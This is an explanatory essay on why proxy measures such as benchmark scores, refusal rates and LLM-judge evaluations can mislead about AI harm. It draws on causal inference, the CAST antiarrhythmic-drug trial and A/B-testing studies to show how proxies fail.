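# Proxy measures and causal evidence in evaluating AI misuse and harm

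## Proxies, causal effects and the chain from model output to harm

Developers, governments and independent researchers evaluate AI systems to find out what the systems can do and what may go wrong when people use them. Most evaluations rest on a proxy, which is something evaluators measure in place of the outcome they care about because it is cheaper, faster or safer to measure. (In drug trials, a proxy is called a surrogate endpoint.) The usual proxy in AI is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score models without human users taking part. But the outcome they care about is generally a harm to people, such as financial loss or illness. Evaluators therefore need to infer how much more harm there will be if, for example, a model scores highly on a test of dangerous knowledge.

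The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Human experts scored 21.1% on its text-only questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam, a recent AI model, among the highest scorers, with the caveat that the test measures virology knowledge relevant to risk "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". The score would be the same whether such a model should be expected to cause many extra deaths or none.

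### From output to harm

Misuse of an AI system does harm only if several things happen in sequence. Somebody with bad intentions has to have access to the model and get past its safeguards, and the model has to produce a useful output. That person then has to understand the output, trust it and act on it. They also need things that text can't provide, such as materials or the manual skill for laboratory work.

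*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes first-order effects, which are a system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, which follow when people use the system.

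Studies of older prediction and recommendation software suggest that its output can change outcomes, but that accuracy alone does not determine whether it will. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching unemployed people to job programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored its advice. A study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak effects or none. But in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

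The remaining obstacles also depend on who is acting. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people acting alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and still lack expertise and physical skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to put the same information to use. States may gain little relative to what they already have, though a small gain on top of a large programme could matter more in absolute terms.

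Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, write the chain as a product:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds at every step × damage per success

Suppose an attack has four steps, and an unaided attacker who reaches each step completes it with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. The whole attack then succeeds 3.6% of the time. An AI system that makes the first step certain raises this to only 4%, while one that makes the last step certain raises it to 36%. Two models could therefore score equally well on tests of those two steps but increase the chance of a successful attack by very different amounts.

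Different kinds of evidence measure different parts of the chain:

| Evidence | Output | Access | User's action | Remaining obstacles | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Red-teaming | yes | in part | no | no | no |
| Usage logs | yes | yes | in part | no | no |
| Human trials | in part | no | yes | in part | rarely |
| Incident reports | no | in part | in part | no | yes, if somebody reports it |

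Jackson and colleagues argue that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, not how likely or serious its misuse would be. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, is slightly more informative because it also tests the safeguards. But Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises end as soon as the harmful content appears. Testers rarely check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

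Usage logs are a company's records of conversations with its model. They show what people ask for and how often, but not what users do after the conversation ends. Incident reports describe harm that has already happened. The workshop participants worried about selective reporting and about attributing harm to AI. For instance, databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution, even where other sources confirm it.

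Human trials measure the middle of the chain, closer to harm than the model's output. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as search engines, people working with the AI system as well, and the AI system working alone. The third condition shows whether participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so these trials still rely on a proxy, in the form of a harmless stand-in task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing whether results on a stand-in predict results on similar tasks, and give 0.25 as an example threshold for R², the share of variation that the prediction accounts for. That threshold is lenient, since a stand-in could pass it and leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

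### What "more harm" means

"How much more harm" is a question about a causal effect, the difference between what happens with an intervention and what would have happened without it. Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the intervention and Y(0) for the same person's outcome without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average causal effect in a population of n people is

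τ = (1/n) × the sum over all n people of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

We can observe only one of the two numbers for each person. If somebody planned a fraud with a chatbot's help, we observe Y(1) but not what the same person would have done that year without the chatbot. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He also stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative. For AI misuse, the sensible alternative is whatever tools people would otherwise use. Uplift is the change in what people can do when they have an AI system, compared with those tools.

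Not everyone uses "uplift" that way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting usages, including one from OpenAI that refers to changes between versions of a model and doesn't involve human performance. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a paper on biology assistants, uses the word for a change in benchmark results. It lists real-world outcomes as "Not measured", but a reader who saw only the title could easily misunderstand what was measured. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. A ratio of 5 can describe a rise in success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%, so it needs to be reported with the baseline.

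Holland's solution is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on each individual. The average of Y(1) − Y(0) equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and those two averages can be estimated from different people. A randomised trial assigns the intervention by chance, so the only systematic difference between the people with AI and the people without it is what the researchers gave them. This holds even for traits that nobody thought to measure. Chance differences can still distort any single trial, but their influence shrinks as the number of participants grows.

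Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) simulates 500 patients and a treatment that does harm on average, with an effect of about −0.5. In one version, a doctor who knows how the treatment will affect each patient treats only those it won't harm. Comparing treated with untreated patients then gives a difference of +2.17, which makes the treatment look beneficial, because the patients who stood to gain from it would also have done well without it. When the doctor instead flips a coin for each patient, the same comparison gives −0.55, close to the true average effect.

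### How a raw comparison misleads

People who use AI have not flipped a coin either. Imagine 2,000 people, half of whom have committed fraud before. Of those with a past, 10% will commit fraud this year, and of the others 1% will. AI use changes neither figure. It is simply more popular among the people with a past:

| | AI users | Frauds by AI users | Non-users | Frauds by non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
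| Past fraud | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| No past fraud | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 28 (2.8%) |

The AI system has no effect on fraud in either group, but anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it nearly triples fraud. Past fraud is a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. If a coin flip had determined who got the AI system, each arm would have had about 500 people from each group and about 55 frauds.

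Comparing rows that have the same value of the confounder also gives the right answer here, but only because the table has a column for it. Ding gives a real case in which leaving out the confounder reversed the conclusion. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet open surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). It looked worse overall because far more of its patients had large stones.

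The bottom row of the fraud table could also reflect reverse causation, where fraud leads to AI use rather than AI use leading to fraud. Suppose that people's pasts have no effect, and that some people who have already begun a fraud then sign up for a chatbot to write their messages. If 82 of the 110 fraudsters (75%) and 918 of the 1,890 honest people (49%) use AI, the totals are identical to those in the table. Dates for when each person began using AI and committing fraud would show which came first, but the data doesn't include them.

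Selection can produce a difference even where the population has none. In the version with the coin, each arm has 55 frauds. If investigators detect 80% of the frauds that involve AI, because the company keeps logs, and 20% of the rest, their files will hold 44 cases with AI and 11 without, a fourfold gap caused entirely by the difference in detection rates.

Comparing attacks made with and without AI may soon become even harder outside a trial. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers work it into their operations in ways that are not obvious. Studies with recruited participants might then be the only way to get a baseline.

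### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Validating Claims About AI* with GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. In their example, a high score is decent evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but poor evidence of general graduate-level reasoning.

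Internal validity is the degree to which a study supports the claim that the intervention, rather than a confounder or some other difference between the groups, produced the result. The fraud table has no internal validity, and even a randomised trial can lose it, for example if people in the control group secretly use a chatbot.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. A trial of students using last year's model may be weak evidence about professional criminals using this year's.

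Strength in one part of a study does not make up for weakness in another. An otherwise flawless trial with a badly chosen outcome measure gives a trustworthy estimate of the effect on that measure, which may not reflect the effect on harm.

### Proxies of proxies

Safety benchmarks have the most trouble with construct validity. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found what they call a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. A designer first turns an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then turns the model's replies into a number. Readers add another step when they treat the number as a measure of real-world outcomes.

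Refusal rates are the standard example of a proxy that does not measure harm directly. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests does not necessarily prevent 95% of the harm, because some people will rephrase the request or go elsewhere, and others could never have acted on the answer. Toxicity scores have the same weakness. A fall from 0.48 to 0.23 may not halve anyone's exposure to harm, because researchers have usually not validated the scale against real outcomes.

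These lapses appear to be common among the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed. By their hand-coded counts, which they regard as indicative, 81% of the benchmarks tested only for risks that the designers had defined in advance, 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and 68% used single exchanges, although real users hold conversations. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm.

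Yu and colleagues propose a partial fix, multiplying the share of requests of a given type that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Combined with frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, these rates imply about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries and one unrefused sexual request in 110. The paper prints a figure for sexual content several times lower, which does not follow from its own inputs. Unrefused sexual requests are therefore roughly 800 times as common as unrefused self-harm requests, even though the two refusal rates look broadly alike.

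Yu and colleagues extend this idea with simulated conversations about suicide attempts by American teenagers. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for the OpenAI model, mainly because the calculation assigns ChatGPT a far larger share of teenage users. This figure is more informative than the failure rate alone, but Yu and colleagues note that it estimates exposure rather than a causal effect. It does not include Y(0), what the same teenagers would have done without a chatbot.

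Researchers disagree about how to use this kind of evidence. Some would keep relying on proxies, provided they have been validated against the outcomes they stand for. Others would require causal evidence from human trials before drawing conclusions about a system's effects on people. A third group would build causal risk models, setting out each step from capability to harm and quantifying it with benchmarks, trials, incident reports and expert judgement.

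## Heart drugs: how a well-correlated proxy hid a rise in deaths

Drug researchers have used proxies for decades, and in many cases somebody later measured the outcome itself. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored in the late 1980s, revealed the classic failure of a proxy. The proxy was a count of irregular heartbeats, and the outcome was death.

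Many people who survive a heart attack later have ventricular premature beats, in which one of the heart's main pumping chambers contracts too early. According to Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, people with such arrhythmias have almost four times the usual risk of cardiac death. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a philosophical paper on the case, describes a plausible mechanism, in which premature beats degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Earlier studies had also accounted for one obvious confounder, the heart's pumping ability. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports that frequent premature beats predicted death regardless of how well the heart pumped.

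Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, were very good at suppressing these beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them for life-threatening or symptomatic arrhythmias, but doctors also prescribed them for premature beats that caused no trouble. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the drugs by 1989. Mike Lauer, a cardiologist and senior official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that many doctors considered a trial unethical because they thought the drugs obviously worked and nobody should have to take a placebo.

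### What the trial found

The investigators recruited people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats per hour and had mild symptoms or none. According to their *Preliminary report* (1989), they took the unusual step of trying the drugs on 2,309 patients before randomising anyone, to see whose arrhythmia would respond. One of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or the newer moricizine) suppressed it in 1,727 of them, or 75%. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

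CAST therefore tested the proxy under favourable conditions. A drug had already suppressed premature beats in every patient in the comparison, so a bad result could not mean that the drugs had failed to suppress them.

In April 1989 an independent safety board looked at the interim data. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebos. The death rate was 2.5 times as high with the drugs, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped both drugs within weeks. The final totals, which Journal Watch (1991) summarised, were slightly higher in both arms:

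| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. It would be wrong to multiply this figure by the 200,000 people then taking the drugs, because many of them had never had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have since made a similar mistake by applying the result to forms of heart disease that CAST did not study.

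A different proxy might not have revealed the rise in deaths. Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other non-fatal events seem much more closely related to death than premature beats do, but they were about equally common in the two arms, so an evaluator who counted them would also have missed the danger.

Moricizine stayed in the trial longer, and the investigators then tested it in a second trial, CAST-II. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients on a placebo or no treatment. CAST-II also stopped early.

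In 1991, nobody knew why encainide and flecainide had killed people. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues proposed in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment* (1995) that the drugs became dangerous when patients had an episode of ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The causes of death fit this idea fairly well. Eleven patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with three on placebo, even though new heart attacks were no more common with the drugs.

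Philosophers disagree about the lesson of CAST. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that Howick presents it as proof that statistical evidence is superior to reasoning about mechanisms, while Holman sees a case of massive bias caused by the drug industry's money. Holman's view helps explain how the drugs became so popular, since Maloney notes that advertisements in medical journals played down their potential to cause arrhythmias. But marketing cannot explain why patients with fewer premature beats died more often, and only a trial that counted deaths could show that they did.

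### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year the investigators stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a valid surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test of whether the treatment affects the proxy should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Later statisticians usually break this down into four conditions, which Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, list in words. Let Z be the treatment, S the proxy and T the true outcome, and let P(T | S) be the probability of the outcome among patients with a given value of the proxy:

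- The treatment affects the proxy: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
- The treatment affects the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
- The proxy predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
- The proxy captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Prentice's own operational version consists of the prediction and capture conditions, written for death rates that vary over time. Capture means that λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t)), where λ(t) is the death rate at time t, S(t) is the history of the proxy up to then, and x is the treatment.

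For CAST, the capture condition would mean that two groups of patients with the same number of premature beats die at the same rate, even if one group takes the drug and the other takes a placebo. The reason for requiring this becomes clear if we split up the death rate in each arm:

P(T | Z) = the sum over all values s of P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

If the capture condition holds, the first factor is the same in both arms, so the treatment can change the death rate only by changing how many patients have each value of the proxy. If patients with fewer premature beats also die less often, a drug that suppresses the beats must lower the death rate. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats but raised the death rate, so at least one of these assumptions was false.

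Showing that a proxy captures a treatment's whole effect is much harder than showing that it predicts an outcome. Researchers need data on both the proxy and the outcome, which means running the kind of trial that the proxy was supposed to replace. They also have to show that there is no difference, and a small trial can easily miss a real one.

A proxy that works for one treatment may not work for another. Prentice gave the example of smoking, which might be a reasonable proxy in a trial of educational programmes against lung cancer but would be useless in a trial of a drug to prevent it, because the drug could work without anybody smoking less. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about proxies in general, and pointed to a large trial in which the intervention improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

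### Why meeting the criteria is not enough

A proxy can meet all four conditions without affecting the outcome. In a hypothetical trial with 200 patients in each arm, half of the patients in each arm are frail, but the researchers can't measure frailty. Frail patients have premature beats, which are themselves harmless, and a 20% risk of death, while robust patients have no premature beats and a 10% risk.

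The drug does two unrelated things. It suppresses the beats in half of the frail patients, which does nothing for their survival, and it halves the risk of death in robust patients by some other mechanism. The researchers would see this:

| | Placebo: patients | Placebo: deaths | Drug: patients | Drug: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature beats | 100 | 20 (20%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| No premature beats | 100 | 10 (10%) | 150 | 15 (10%) |
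| Everyone | 200 | 30 (15%) | 200 | 25 (12.5%) |

The drug reduces both premature beats and deaths, and patients with premature beats die more often. Within each row the death rate is the same in both arms, so the capture condition holds exactly. Yet the drug prevents deaths through another mechanism, and suppressing the beats has not saved anyone. Suppose a second drug suppresses the beats just as well but lacks that other mechanism. A regulator relying on the "validated" proxy would expect it to prevent five deaths per 200 patients, but it would prevent none.

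Frailty is a confounder here, even in a randomised trial. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers measure the proxy after treatment has begun. Only the drug is assigned at random, so patients with the same number of premature beats a month later may differ in other ways between the two arms. In the example, all the placebo patients without beats are robust, but a third of the drug patients without beats are frail.

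One precaution is to check across many trials whether larger effects on the proxy go with larger effects on the outcome, a relationship known as trial-level surrogacy.

### The surrogate paradox

The second drug in the example is useless but not harmful. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a proxy that correlates with good outcomes but makes outcomes worse. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe three ways this can happen.

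**A direct effect that bypasses the proxy.** Suppose that a drug lowers the proxy by 2 units and that each unit of the proxy adds 1 death per 100 patients. Through the proxy, the drug prevents 2 deaths. But it also adds 3 deaths per 100 patients in some other way, for instance by poisoning the liver. The net effect is

(−2 × 1) + 3 = +1 death per 100 patients

Both facts about the proxy are true and causal in this example. Measuring them more precisely would not help, because neither includes the 3 deaths that the drug directly causes. If the drug directly caused 1 death instead of 3, it would prevent 1 death overall, and the proxy would overstate the benefit but correctly show that there was one.

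Fleming and DeMets report an analysis of 50 randomised trials of older ways to lower cholesterol, including diets, hormones and several kinds of drug. On average, these treatments reduced cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. However, deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%, so even deaths from heart disease would have been a misleading proxy for overall mortality.

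A confounder that affects both a proxy and an outcome can make the proxy look harmful when it is protective. Fever is a simpler example than heartbeats. Suppose a severe infection raises a patient's temperature by 2 degrees and, apart from the fever's effect, adds 10 deaths per 100 patients. Suppose also that each degree of fever prevents 2 deaths per 100 patients by helping the body fight the infection. Patients with severe infections then have 10 − 4 = 6 more deaths per 100 than patients with mild ones, or 3 more for each degree of fever. Anyone who took that correlation to be causal would expect a drug that lowers temperature by 1 degree to prevent 3 deaths per 100 patients, but it would cause 2.

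A drug can lower a harmful proxy on average and still increase deaths, even with no confounder and no effect on survival except through the proxy. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, the drug lowers the proxy by 2 units in 80 patients whose survival does not depend on it. In the other 20, the drug raises the proxy by 1 unit, and each unit raises their risk of death by 10 percentage points. The proxy falls by an average of 1.4 units across the group, and each one-unit increase causes an average of 2 deaths per 100 patients, so multiplying the two averages predicts 2.8 fewer deaths. Instead, there are 2 more deaths, because the drug lowers the proxy only in patients whose survival does not depend on it and raises it in those whose survival does.

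CAST's design makes this last explanation unlikely for encainide and flecainide, since the investigators randomised only patients whose premature beats a drug had already suppressed. A confounder could explain why suppressing the beats did no good. But without a direct effect of the drugs, there would have been extra deaths only if the beats had somehow protected patients, which seems implausible. The drugs most likely did direct harm, as Greenberg and colleagues' proposal would also imply.

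*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns the three possibilities into questions for researchers to ask before relying on a proxy. If the answer to each is "probably not", they can be more confident in the proxy. But the answers are judgements based on background knowledge, and cardiologists in 1985 might well have answered "probably not" to all three.

### Proxies that work, and approval on condition

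Doctors kept using proxies after CAST, for good reasons. Measuring the true outcome can require enormous trials. Fleming and DeMets estimate that a trial of finasteride, a drug that might prevent prostate cancer, could have needed more than 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptomatic disease or death, but only about a third as many if it used biopsy results. In other cases, measuring the true outcome would be unethical. Regulators have licensed anthrax vaccines based on antibodies in the blood because researchers cannot deliberately expose volunteers to anthrax.

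Some proxies have predicted patient outcomes well. In a trial of Scandinavian heart patients, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Low-dose diuretics lower blood pressure and prevent strokes and heart attacks. Fleming and DeMets accept blood pressure as a reliable proxy for the benefits of these diuretics, but warn that it could still mislead about a new drug with different side effects.

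A proxy can also understate a treatment's benefits. Maloney notes that beta blockers helped people with arrhythmias survive after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to premature beats. A regulator who judged treatments only by their effect on those beats could have approved encainide and undervalued beta blockers.

The FDA's compromise is accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992 for drugs that treat serious conditions and have no adequate alternative. A company can sell such a drug based on a plausible proxy, such as a shrinking tumour, but must run a confirmatory trial that measures whether patients benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

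The FDA approved flosequinan, an early drug for heart failure, because it helped some patients to exercise for longer, but required a trial that counted deaths as a condition of approval. Mortality turned out to be 43% higher with the drug, and the manufacturer withdrew it, although patients had been taking it in the meantime.

Some cancer drugs that regulators approved because they delayed tumour growth did not lengthen patients' lives in later trials. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer on that basis and later revoked the approval. Drugs have tended to reach full approval or withdrawal sooner when the company had begun its confirmatory trial before the accelerated approval. The FDA can also be lenient about which proxies it accepts. In 2021 it gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of the 11 members of its advisory committee had recommended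 approval.

A plausible proxy is a weak basis for permanent approval, and approving drugs before their benefits are confirmed depends heavily on regulators insisting on confirmation later. A drug that lacks this confirmation isn't necessarily harmful.

Proxies for the harm done by AI systems, such as refusal rates, can produce the paradox in the same three ways. Training a model to refuse more requests could make its other answers more harmful. High refusal rates could correlate with low harm only because cautious developers also attract fewer malicious users. The extra refusals could also go mainly to people who would never have acted on the answers.

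## Software changes: testing whether an evaluation predicts effects on users

Software companies can check a proxy against the real outcome far more often than drug companies can. Before they change a product, many run an A/B test, a randomised trial in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. But these tests are slow. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) report in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* that measuring how a change affects people's use of an AI assistant takes seven days at Meta, and that teams have more candidate changes than they can test. Evaluating a new version on a fixed set of tasks exposes no users to it, so teams may be tempted to release any change that scores well.

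Developers are poor at predicting which changes will help. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end with the release of a successful change. Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments because some important measure got worse, according to its *Confidence blog*. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) works out when an evaluation is good enough to replace an A/B test.

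### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

Companies usually validate an evaluation by comparing its judge, often a language model that grades outputs, with human raters. In Schultzberg's main example, a customer-support chatbot, the judge marks whether each reply resolves the customer's problem. The real outcome is whether the problem stays solved, meaning the customer needs no human agent and does not contact support again within seven days.

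Suppose the judge and the human raters agree about every reply, and a change makes the replies longer and more thorough. Both may prefer the new replies, even if customers stop reading halfway through and write in again. The company would have an accurate measure of reply quality but not know how the change affected its customers.

The company needs trial-level surrogacy, which means that across many past changes, the effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome. This is easy to confuse with unit-level surrogacy, where the treatment in a single trial affects each person's outcome only through the proxy (the capture condition among Prentice's criteria). Schultzberg proves that either can hold without the other.

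A company might test a series of changes that each raise the score by 1 or 2 points. If every change affects customers only through the score, unit-level surrogacy holds. But higher-scoring replies could still help customers in half of the trials and do equal harm in the other half, regardless of whether the score rose by 1 point or 2. The company then could not predict from a rise in the score whether the next change would help customers.

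The average change in a score can perfectly predict the average change in the outcome even when unit-level surrogacy fails in every trial. This would happen if every change shifted the average outcome by exactly as much as the average score, but each customer's score was a noisy measurement. Among customers with the same score, those with the new version would still do better, because the score only partly reflects what the change did for them.

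Cancer trials show that a proxy can predict how individual patients will fare but be a poor predictor of a treatment's effects. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses 12 trials of drug treatment before breast cancer surgery. Patients with no detectable cancer left at surgery relapsed or died at only 44% of the rate of other patients. But differences in how well treatments cleared the cancer explained just 3% of the variation between trials in their effects on relapse and death. Survival without disease was a much better proxy in eight trials of drugs for a different group of breast cancer patients, where effects on it explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

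### The release rule

Let τ_S be a change's true effect on the evaluation score and τ_Y its true effect on the outcome. The company observes X, which is τ_S plus some noise, and chooses a limit α on the risk of error. Schultzberg's rule is:

- Release the change if P(τ_Y ≤ 0 | X) ≤ α.
- Drop it if P(τ_Y > 0 | X) ≤ α.
- Otherwise, run an A/B test.

The company estimates these probabilities from past changes of the same kind, for which it has both an evaluation result and an A/B test. In the simplest version, the two true effects follow a joint normal distribution across changes. For a change with an observed score difference of x, the effect on the outcome is then normally distributed with

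mean = μ_Y + [Ω_SY / (Ω_SS + σ²)] × (x − μ_S)

variance = Ω_YY − Ω_SY² / (Ω_SS + σ²)

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes, Ω_SS and Ω_YY are the variances of the true effects, Ω_SY is their covariance, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the new evaluation. A noisier evaluation moves the prediction closer to the average effect of past changes and makes it more uncertain.

In the chatbot example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 percentage points and the share of problems solved by 0.05 points. The true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points for the score and 0.3 points for the share of problems solved, and the effect on the score explains 60% of the variation in the effect on the outcome (R² = 0.6). The noise in the evaluation has a standard deviation of 1 point. If a new change raises the measured score by 1 point, its expected effect on the share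 of problems solved is about 0.10 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The change therefore has about a 33% chance of doing no good or doing harm.

With α set at 10%, the company can release a change untested only if the score rises by at least 2.94 points, and drop one untested only if the score falls by at least 3.02 points. About 14% of changes meet the first condition and 6% meet the second, so the company still has to test the other 80%. With an R² of 0.3 it would have to test 97%, and even with an excellent proxy, with an R² of 0.9, it would have to test 57%.

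The rule also ignores the size of errors. It limits how often the company releases a change that doesn't help, but it counts a change that lowers the share of problems solved by 0.01 percentage points the same as one that lowers it by 5.

### How noise hides a real relationship

Evaluation results and A/B tests both contain noise, which weakens the correlation between them even if the true effects are closely related. A weak correlation in a company's records therefore doesn't show that the evaluation is useless.

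The reliability of each measurement is the variance of the true effects divided by that variance plus the variance of the noise. In the chatbot example, the reliability of the evaluation is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and that of the A/B tests is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. The observed R² is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

This evaluation would fail the 0.25 threshold that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example for stand-in tasks, even though its true R² is 0.6.

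Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known noise variances before calculating R². The correction works well in simulations with 200 past changes, but it can greatly overestimate R². If the company ran A/B tests only on changes that had passed an informal check, the scores in its records vary too little, and subtracting the noise can give an estimate of 1 when the true R² is 0.6. The correction also overestimates R² if the company calculates the score and the outcome from the same user sessions, because their errors are then correlated. With an error correlation of 0.5, the estimated R² averages 0.98, and the rule exceeds its 10% limit on bad releases.

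### How a judge can reverse the result

The company can reduce noise by adding more tasks. A biased judge is a worse problem, because adding tasks makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Suppose that a new version of the chatbot gives good answers 72% of the time, up from 70% for the old version. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 85% of the new version's, perhaps because their style is less familiar. It also passes 20% of the bad answers from both versions.

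| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good answers | 70% | 72% |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 0.90 × 70 = 63.0 | 0.85 × 72 = 61.2 |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 0.20 × 30 = 6.0 | 0.20 × 28 = 5.6 |
| Measured score | 69.0% | 66.8% |

A real improvement of 2 points shows up as a decline of 2.2. If the judge had recognised 90% of good answers from both versions, the measured score would have risen by 1.4 points, which understates the improvement but has the right sign.

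This is another reason agreement with human raters can be misleading. If the raters are always right, the judge in the table agrees with them on 87% of the old version's answers and about 84% of the new version's. Both figures seem acceptable, and a company that reported only their average would miss the difference between them, which reverses the result.

In Schultzberg's example, a drop of 3 percentage points in the judge's ability to recognise good answers turns an improvement of 2 points into an apparent decline of 0.25 points. If the company knew only that the judge's accuracy differed by up to 3 points between versions, the true effect could lie anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. One known cause of such differences is that language models tend to favour their own writing. The company can correct for these differences by having people label a sample of answers from both versions and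 estimating the judge's error rates separately for each.

### Results from headlines and chatbots

Schultzberg tested the rule on 183 headline changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of A/B tests in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

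Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale before releasing a headline untested, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test. The rule should require testing when the evidence is this weak. However, the result is only weak evidence about evaluations in general, because a headline can attract clicks by withholding the point, so there was little reason to expect clarity to predict clicks.

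The Meta study used a more relevant evaluation, a classifier that predicts from a conversation whether the user will come back within six hours. Li and colleagues compared its predictions with 113 later results from eight experiments, each result comparing a new version of the assistant with the existing one. The raw score gave 72 confident predictions, of which 24 were right, 31 pointed in the wrong direction, and the rest could not be judged because the experiments were inconclusive. Before the experiments began, Li and colleagues had also fixed a formula that combined the score with other information. It gave 75 confident predictions, of which 58 were right and none pointed in the wrong direction.

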